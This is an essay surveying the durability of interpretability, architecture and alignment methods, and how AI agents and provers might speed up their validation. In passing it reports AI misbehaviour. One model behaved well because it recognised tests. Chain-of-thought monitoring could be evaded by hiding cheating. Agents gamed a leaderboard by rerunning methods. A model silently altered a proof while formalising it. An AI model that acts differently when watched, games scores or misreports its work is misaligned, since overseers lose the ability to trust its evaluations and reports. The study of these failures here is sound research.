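The team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It had predicted that a classifier made of a few understandable parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this prediction seems to have been mostly false. The team also says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it judged new SAEs by how well they combined low reconstruction error with sparsity, without checking whether the SAEs helped with any task.

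An SAE can do well on reconstruction and still learn mostly the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. In the conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

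Superposition could be a correct account of networks even if the standard SAE objective is a poor way to find the features. DPO's failures were easier to diagnose because researchers knew its premises and could find the one that had failed. They can't do the same for SAEs in a real language model because they don't have a list of the true features.

SAEs do have one advantage over probes, which is that they produce features without labelled examples, so a researcher doesn't have to know what to look for. In a well-known grammar dataset, one feature repeatedly differed from the official labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that many of the labels were wrong. A vote among three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample. Logistic regression revealed the same problem, but the single feature was much better at classifying the mislabelled sentences. In *Takeaways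 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers acknowledge that some future form of SAE may prove useful. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the loss of interest in SAEs "an overcorrection".

DeepMind's team still uses interpretability tools and cites an example from Anthropic of what they can do. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it, a form of steering, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The tests had stopped measuring what the developers cared about, and steering partly fixed this. Steering has little theory behind it, and Hua had no principled reason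 to expect it to transfer, yet it worked on a frontier model and, more weakly, on Mamba.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Reading the chain of thought requires no theory or access to the activations. If a model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the program, a person or another model can notice the plan.

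The usefulness of monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on how developers train it. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so the written reasoning is informative only as long as the model needs to write things down to get the answer right. If a later model can do more of the work inside its layers, it may write less or leave out the important step. If a developer also penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, such passages will become rarer, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it.

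Neither change requires a new architecture. A monitor would keep running but flag less, which could look like an improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI said that chain-of-thought monitoring had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

A probe is also tied to the model it was fitted on, because the same position in the list of activations can represent something else after retraining. Replacing a probe is easy, though. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 labelled examples per probe, and a developer can reuse the same examples on the next model. By contrast, if a new model stops writing down its reasoning, the developer would have to change how the model is trained to restore it.

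## Changes to the transformer: how many published gains survive retesting

Alignment researchers rarely rerun many of each other's methods under the same conditions. The 2018 retest of image-classifier defences covered only nine. Researchers who work on model performance have done more of this. In 2021 and 2026, two teams compared dozens of published changes to the transformer using the same code, data and training settings. Nearly all of these changes had beaten a standard model in their inventors' experiments, and the better score was the main reason to adopt them. The retests therefore show how often other researchers can reproduce a gain found by experiment.

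These results are only loosely comparable to alignment. A change that makes a model worse at its tasks usually shows up in the next test, whereas an alignment method can fail while its score improves, as when a model over-optimises a reward. Both teams kept the transformer and varied only parts of it, which is a milder test than replacing the architecture or the training procedure. Neither team sorted the changes by how much theory supported them, so there is no separate survival rate for theoretically grounded methods.

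### More than 40 changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 modifications in the code Google used for its T5 language model. Their baseline was a standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They pretrained each version on web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version separately to translate English into German.

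Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. The ones that did were mostly simple, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Other successful ones came from the codebase that the team used for the retest, which suggests that some gains depend on undocumented details of the code. Some changes helped on one task and hurt on another. Transparent attention scored slightly above the baseline on translation (26.80 against 26.62) but far below it on language understanding (54.3 against 71.7).

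To check whether they had made mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. All six who replied confirmed that the new code was correct.

The modifications may also have needed their own hyperparameters, since the team kept these almost entirely fixed. To check, they tuned one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on their initial result. The best lowered the prediction error from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about three fifths of the gap to the baseline's 2.182. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should not depend much on hyperparameters. But the shared settings came from earlier work on a standard transformer, which gave the baseline an advantage.

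### Nineteen changes, five years later

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so there are 19.

Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers measured average accuracy on 12 standard tasks, such as answering science questions and predicting the last word of a story. The baseline scored 48.29%. To measure chance variation, they trained the baseline three times from different random starts and found a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. They also trained it on a different make of chip and got almost the same average.

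Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, seven were indistinguishable from it, and six were worse. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. After the correction, only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, were still significant, as were five of the six harmful changes.

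Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights normally add up to 1. Softpick subtracts the average weight from each and sets any negative result to zero. With four tokens weighted 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the average is 0.25, so only the first keeps any weight. The network rescales its activations to keep them within a manageable range, and HybridNorm changes where it does this.

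| Change | What it does | Difference from baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, in points | Difference at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales activations before attention, but after the feed-forward part of each layer | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
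| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the feed-forward part | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second running total that changes more slowly | −2.03 | Training failed |
| SSMax | Multiplies attention scores by a learned factor | −6.21 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weighs each token separately, so the weights need not add up to 1 | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The two successes are less certain than they look. HybridNorm's score at 1.2 billion parameters comes from a single run, and the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as if it were exact. A t-test that accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Softpick was run three times, and its reported p-value of 0.0053 against the baseline rises to about 0.10 when corrected for 19 tests.

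Sigmoid Attention shows why the choice of test matters. Its error at predicting text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, so a retest that measured nothing else would have placed it close to the baseline. But its accuracy on the 12 tasks fell by 16 points. On the task of predicting a story's last word, which requires the model to find one particular earlier word, accuracy fell from 42% to near zero. (The drops that Zhao and colleagues give for individual tasks add up to only about two thirds of the total, so some of their figures must be wrong.)

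### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, and nine of the 12 finished training. Seven of these had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, two of them by margins within the noise. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, which is more than most of them had gained before. The researchers trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But if chance variation is about as large as at 1.2 billion parameters, it would explain only a small part of them. Some of the modifications that appeared to do nothing may therefore have small real benefits that one run could not detect. The ranking of the seven changed a lot, with Softpick falling from first to sixth.

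The other three modifications failed to train. HyperConnections and SSMax had already done worse than the baseline at the smaller size, so only HybridNorm had a measured gain that disappeared with scale. Its training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 from each of three random starts, so the failure was probably not bad luck.

Zhao and colleagues link each of the three failures to an instability described in earlier work. For HybridNorm, that work dates from 2020 and studied networks that rescale activations after a layer instead of before it. In these networks, variation in the activations grows with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers where the smaller had 24. If this explanation is right, a developer who knew the theory would have known to check for a specific risk before paying for the larger run, even though the score at 1.2 billion parameters did not reveal it.

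However, the researchers drew these links after seeing the failures, and they did not test them by changing depth alone, since the larger model was also wider. In HybridNorm's case, the gradients, which determine the size of each weight update, looked normal until just before the collapse. The HyperConnections result is also weaker because the team tested a simplified version that leaves out part of the original design.

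Zhao and colleagues did not tune any modification individually, because they wanted to compare all of them under the same conditions. Some that failed might have worked with tuning. LayerScale, one of the modifications that did significantly worse, had helped when its inventors tuned other settings to go with it. In alignment, DeepMind's debate training needed a lower learning rate than usual, so a retest with fixed settings might well have recorded debate as a failure. But few developers can search for new settings on their largest models, so fixed settings are closer to the conditions in which many methods must work.

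### Methods that lasted without a correct theory

Some of the most durable methods in deep learning had no explanation when people adopted them, or had a faulty one.

SwiGLU is a design for the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which processes each token separately. The original design multiplies the token's activations *x* by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. SwiGLU multiplies *x* by two matrices, *W* and *V*, passes one result through a smooth curve called Swish, and multiplies the two results together number by number:

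output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested SwiGLU with smaller matrices to keep the total number of parameters the same, and it still lowered the prediction error from 1.677 to 1.636. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

SwiGLU was one of the few clear winners in the 2021 retest, but this is weak confirmation because Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU, also worked on the retest and had used the same codebase. The better evidence is that developers kept using it. By 2026, SwiGLU was part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline.

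Queiruga's *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) reported that relatives of SwiGLU dominate the most capable language models. It proposed that this is because, when a network learns to reproduce a mathematical function, the error of these designs falls with the cube of the number of parameters, while the older design's falls with the square. Doubling the parameters would then cut the error by a factor of eight instead of four. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for the success as poorly understood and looks for them in the training process. Developers had been using SwiGLU for years before either explanation appeared.

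Adam is an optimiser, an algorithm that sets how far each weight moves at each training step. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with consistently small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Kingma and Ba published Adam with a proof that it converges to the best solution on convex problems, where any local minimum is the best one overall.

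*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) found an error in that proof. The proof assumed that the effective learning rate never rises, but Adam's can. The paper gives a simple problem in which Adam ends up at the worst possible answer. A single weight *x* must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradient repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The gradients add up to 1 over a full cycle, so the loss rises with *x* and the best answer is −1. If Adam's running average gives very heavy weight to recent gradients, the large gradient enters it at once and shrinks its own step. In units of the learning rate, *x* moves down by about 1.05, then up by 0.76 and 0.97, so it drifts upwards until it reaches 1.

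That example uses an unusual setting, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is some problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a repaired version, AMSGrad, which keeps the largest average of squared gradients so far to prevent the learning rate from rising. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Phong, 2019) showed that AMSGrad's proof also contained an error and suggested several corrections.

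People kept using Adam despite this. Every run in the 2026 retest used AdamW, a close variant. The proof had never covered the way people used Adam, because it assumes a convex problem and a shrinking step size. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and developers often keep the step size constant.

Batch normalization rescales each activation to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and argued that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the rescaling and changing the noise at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network trained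 almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than one without it. Adding the same noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, which allows larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another possible cause, that the method separates the length of each weight vector from its direction. At the time of this dispute, most deep learning models used batch normalization by default. Today's language models still rescale activations, but they usually do so separately for each token instead of using batch normalization.

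These three methods are famous because they survived, so their success is weak evidence about the odds for a typical tuned method, which the retests suggest are poor. Thousands of developers also tried them on many models and would have noticed slower training or worse scores, a test that few alignment methods face.

### A theory that lets developers tune on a small model

Hyperparameters that suit a small model often fail on a large one, and searching for new ones on the largest models is too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) introduced a method for reusing the small model's hyperparameters on the large one. It relies on maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the width of the network (the number of activations in a layer).

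The problem appears in a tiny network whose output is the input multiplied by *V*·*U*, where *U* and *V* are lists of *n* random numbers and *n* is the network's width. With the usual rules and a learning rate of 1, one training step changes the output for an input of 1 by about θ × (*n* + 1), where θ depends on the training example. The change is about 32 times as large at a width of 8,192 as at 256. If the developer lowers the whole learning rate to compensate, the input layer *U* hardly learns. Maximal update parametrization divides the learning rate of *V* by *n*, multiplies that of *U* by *n*, and starts *V* with smaller numbers. One step then changes the output by about 2θ at any width.

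In experiments with image classifiers, the best learning rate under the usual rules shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under the new rules it stayed the same. A developer can therefore search for settings on a small model and copy them to a large one:

- **BERT-large (350 million parameters).** The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model of 13 million parameters, at a total cost of about one BERT-large training run. The copied settings gave an error of 1.683, against 1.731 for the published settings. Copying settings without the new rules made training fail.
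- **GPT-3 (6.7 billion parameters).** The small model had 40 million parameters, and the search cost 7% of the large model's pretraining. The large model's error was 1.98, against 2.03 with GPT-3's original settings, and across the full set of tests it was comparable to a GPT-3 model twice its size.

Yang and colleagues report two flaws in their GPT-3 comparison. The baseline used a different form of attention by mistake. They also trained the new model at higher numerical precision because training kept failing at the usual precision.

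The theory covers little besides width. The evidence that settings transfer to deeper networks, larger batches or longer training comes from experiments. Settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights), do not transfer, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), later research found that transfer works mainly early in training, and that developers have to adjust weight decay to extend it.

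Researchers have also had to derive the rules again as training methods changed. The original version covered only plain gradient descent. Yang and colleagues derived a version for Adam, in which the learning rate of the hidden layers is inversely proportional to width, and transformers needed a further change to how they calculate attention scores. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues found the original mathematics hard to extend, so in *Extending μP* (2026) they used a simpler approach to derive rules for six more optimisers, including Muon, which updates whole matrices of weights together. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best learning rate for Muon still shifts somewhat with width, but that copied settings remain nearly optimal because small errors in the rate do little harm. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) aims to keep the theory's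 conditions satisfied throughout training with Muon.

New architectures require similar work. For networks with several parallel paths, *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the requirement on each layer with a requirement on the average across the network. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine attention with state-space layers like Mamba's. It also credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, a 2026 result that applies only to linear networks, which are much simpler than any in use. So people relied on the theory for about four years with a derivation but no full proof. The formulas changed with each optimiser, but the principle that each layer should learn at a rate independent of width stayed much the same.

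In their 2026 retest, Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at widths of 2,048 and 3,072. Under the theory's rules for Adam, the rate for the hidden layers should have been a third lower at the larger width. Nobody has tested whether that change would have preserved HybridNorm's gain.

Few settings in alignment methods have a rule like this. Developers set the strength of the RLHF penalty, the word limit for a debate critic and the sparsity penalty of an autoencoder by trying different values. The closest equivalent is the 2026 theorem that relates the permitted divergence in RLHF to the number of human comparisons. Copying settings from a small model to a large one also requires that both models have the same problem. Prediction error means the same thing at 40 million parameters as at 6.7 billion. But a small model may be unable to find flaws in a reward signal that a large one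 would exploit, so a penalty strong enough for the small model could be too weak for the large one.

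## Time to validation: how long each method took, and whether AI provers shorten it

Some alignment methods took years to reach their first test at scale, meaning a test on the kind of system the method is for, at about the size developers were using at the time. The table gives the publication year of each method or its theory, and the year of that test.

| Method | What stands behind it | Published | First test at scale | Gap |
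|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A stated objective | 2018 | 2018, image classifiers | None |
| Randomized smoothing | A proof | 2019 | 2019, ImageNet photographs | None |
| DPO | A derivation | 2023 | 2023, language models of up to 6 billion parameters | None |
| Sparse autoencoders | An explanation | 2023 | 2025, comparison with ordinary probes | 2 years |
| seL4 | A proof | 2005, start of design | 2009, the whole kernel | 4 years |
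| RLHF | Mostly tuning | 2017 | 2022, InstructGPT | 5 years |
| Debate | A proof | 2018 | 2026, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | 8 years |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A proof | 2023 | None so far | At least 3 years |
| χ² penalty on situations | A proof | 2024 | None so far, only simulations and a chatbot | At least 2 years |
| Gatekeepers for advanced AI | A proof | 2024 | None so far | At least 2 years |
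| Prover-estimator debate | A proof | 2025 | None so far, only a first trial version | At least 1 year |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models by debate in 2024, which would shorten the gap for debate to six years. But they measured whether the judge ruled correctly, while the 2026 DeepMind study also tested whether the trained model's own answers improved.

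In these examples, theoretical grounding does not seem to have slowed validation. DPO is based on a derivation and randomized smoothing on a proof, and in both cases the paper that presented the mathematics also reported large experiments. RLHF, which is mostly tuned, took five years to validate.

Most of the methods that took a long time to validate were designed for systems that did not exist yet. Debate had to wait for machines that could hold a real conversation, and RLHF had to wait for language models worth training. When DPO and smoothing were introduced, anyone could download a suitable model and test them the same week.

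This also explains why people tend to think of grounded methods as slow. Researchers can't tune a method on a system that doesn't exist yet, so they have to prepare for future systems by reasoning about them. The resulting methods can't be validated until those systems are built, and this delay looks like a drawback of theory.

The explanation doesn't cover seL4, because suitable chips existed when the team started, and the team spent four years on the design and the proof. The wait for capable debaters accounts for only about five of debate's eight years, since GPT-4 could argue both sides of a question in 2023. In the other three, several teams tried to make debate work with language models, and DeepMind's team had to find workable rules and settings. Theorists were repairing the mathematics during the same period, but this did not delay the test, because DeepMind used a game close to the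 original.

### A model with invented numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows when the delay matters. Suppose developers replace their models once a year. A tuned fix takes six months to develop, and each model change breaks it with probability 0.5. A grounded method takes five years to develop, and each change breaks it with probability 0.15. If nobody repairs either one, the probability of still working after *n* changes is 0.5ⁿ for the tuned fix and 0.85ⁿ for the grounded method.

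In year 2, the tuned fix works with probability 0.25 and the grounded method isn't ready. In year 6, the tuned fix works with probability about 0.02 and the grounded method with probability about 0.38. The grounded method is clearly better from year 5 onwards, although by then it is more likely than not to have failed.

In practice, developers repair things. Suppose they can always get the tuned fix working again within six months of a failure. In an average year it has a 50% chance of breaking and is then out of action for half the year, so it works

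1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the time, and this figure does not fall as the years pass.

| Year | Tuned fix, no repairs | Tuned fix, repaired within 6 months | Grounded method, no repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 75% | not ready |
| 4 | 6% | about 75% | not ready |
| 6 | 2% | about 75% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 75% | 20% |

The repaired fix does better than the grounded method in every year, but the comparison is unfair because researchers can repair theories too. If each repair took six months, the grounded method would work 92.5% of the time once it was ready. With two-year repairs it would work about 74% of the time, since it would last 5.7 years on average between repairs and then be unavailable for two. Two years is not a pessimistic assumption, because theorists took three years to find the first repair for debate's obfuscated arguments problem.

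Even with six-month repairs, the grounded method takes until year 25 to make up for its late start. By year 5 the tuned fix has already provided about three and a half years of working protection, and the grounded method gains only 0.175 years on it each year after that. This calculation treats every year as equally important. If most of the danger comes in year 8, the grounded method does better because it protects for a larger share of that year.

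The calculation also favors the tuned fix, because it assumes developers notice a failure immediately. If they need six months to notice it and another six to repair it, the fix works only half the time. Some failures may be impossible to repair, such as when raters can no longer follow what a model is doing.

### Repairs that take days

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents can do this repair work. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful help), reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, they chose an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

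Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers or using benchmark questions, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

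The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if training raises a model's rate of resisting jailbreaks from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%.

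For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran one leading method per failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. The methods also did better in almost every comparison when an AI auditor invented new scenarios and talked to the model over several turns. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised against only one did not find a fix that generalised.

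The side effects are less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a significant drop in general ability, but their test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, to propose methods in up to eight hours. The researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so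 partly reflects luck. In a fairer comparison, they gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

Another experiment came closer to what a developer does between releases. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

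These results provide much evidence about the speed of repair but little about ageing. The methods also worked on larger models, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a routine part of training. The agents also need a benchmark, so they can repair only failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

In the invented example, cutting repair time from six months to two days would raise the share of time the tuned fix works from 75% to more than 99%, as long as developers noticed each failure at once. If they took three months to notice, the fix would work about 87% of the time. Faster repair therefore makes detection the main source of delay. It also makes overfitting to the tests more likely. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, a monitor flagged 39 as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same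 method hoping to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The agents' methods also relied partly on theory. For power seeking, 95% of them used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, and one experiment suggested that the choice of training objective mattered more than the data. An objective derived from theory can thus speed up a search that otherwise relies on trial and error.

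### Proofs that take hours

AI systems have also made proofs easier to produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, the proof-checking program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for doubly-efficient debate. About a month earlier, Anthropic had put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarks "hardly caused a stir".

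The manuscripts without a Lean version are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the collection as raw research data. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

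If each group of manuscripts answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one problem in eleven, which is remarkable for open problems. The real rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a particular debate protocol is safe needs an answer to that question, and the model may not find one.

AI provers should shorten validation most where the proof was the slow part, as it was for seL4. They could remove most of that work, as ARIA also hopes. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, expects such practical problems to be easier than research mathematics, and gives the example of proving that a set of security policies is consistent and, under certain assumptions, achieves its purpose.

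AI provers could also catch mistakes sooner. Lean would have rejected the faulty first version of the prover-estimator theorem and the original convergence proof for Adam, because each proof was missing a step.

### When the checked proof is a different proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released a written proof along with the Lean code, but a Lean certificate covers only the Lean version of an argument.

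Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. In one place, the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker, and it uses a different calculation. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

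Bastounis and colleagues reproduce the effect with a school-level problem: show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned code that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that the code passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

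This matters for ageing because developers use the written explanation to decide what to check when models change. Suppose an AI system supplies a readable argument that a monitoring method works, and a Lean proof of the same theorem that uses a different argument. The theorem is safe to use. But if the readable argument attributes the result to the wrong feature of the model, developers could keep checking that feature and miss that the Lean proof's assumption no longer holds. To avoid this, they would need to read the assumptions in the Lean statement itself.

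Reading proofs has become a bottleneck. OpenAI says its model has also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced it is correct.

### What a faster proof does not test

An AI prover can prove a guarantee without showing that its assumptions hold. A fast prover in 2018 would have confirmed the first debate theorem immediately, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

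Some assumptions are about people. Suppose a debate protocol is safe as long as raters get no more than 1% of the final small questions wrong. To measure an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

judgements on questions whose answers the researchers already know. No prover can supply them. The result would also apply only to the arguments that the raters saw. A debater trained for longer may learn to present the same questions in a more misleading way, as DeepMind's critic did with its judge, and then somebody has to collect the judgements again.

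Other assumptions are about models, such as the assumption that training finds the winning strategy. Researchers can prove this for simplified learners, but they need experiments to find out whether a particular language model behaves like one, and new experiments for each new training procedure.

AI provers can, however, shorten the list of things to test. They might find a protocol that tolerates more rater errors, or prove that every protocol needs a given assumption, which would save years of looking for one that doesn't. They can also test a method's mathematical assumptions. Debate's advantage over marking a single answer depends on the unproved belief that PSPACE is larger than NP. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely held belief about how hard certain problems are. If such results hold up, some theorems will lose their premises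 even if AI models don't change.

### Which research is easiest to automate

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that how easily research can be automated depends largely on how people can evaluate it. If an experiment or a formal proof can show whether an idea works, developers can train AI systems on that feedback and reject the bad ideas. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people must judge the argument itself. He expects this kind of research to be harder to automate and notes that people have a poor record of judging it. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major advances in conceptual research.

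The benchmark repairs and the mathematical manuscripts both fit Carlsmith's argument, since a program could score the repairs and check many of the manuscripts. Critics have replied that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. One of them found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb neurotransmitters, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. One experiment probably timed something else, such as how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells, and somebody has to think of that explanation. Carlsmith agrees that this takes conceptual thinking, but he does not count it as conceptual research because people can test the explanation once an AI system suggests it.

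The critic answered that people can usually verify a flaw that an AI system points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks the same difficulty exists in other fields, such as when developers ask an AI system for a better network architecture, and that alignment is not special in this respect unless the system is deliberately holding ideas back.

The history of debate partly supports the critic. Researchers had known the theorems for doubly-efficient debate for three years before Holland, Zhu and Xue pointed out that an honest debater can leak hidden information to the judge. Checking the proofs in Lean could not have revealed this problem. But once they had identified it, they could analyse it mathematically, which supports Carlsmith's side of the argument.

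Another reply is that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because revenue and chip production provide objective measures of capability and a developer who fails can usually try again. Carlsmith considers this very possible, and it is one reason he favours restraint in developing more capable systems. In the invented example, if automation made developers replace their models twice a year instead of once, the grounded method's chance of still working in year 6 would fall from 38% to 14%. A tuned fix that still took six months to repair would work only half the time.
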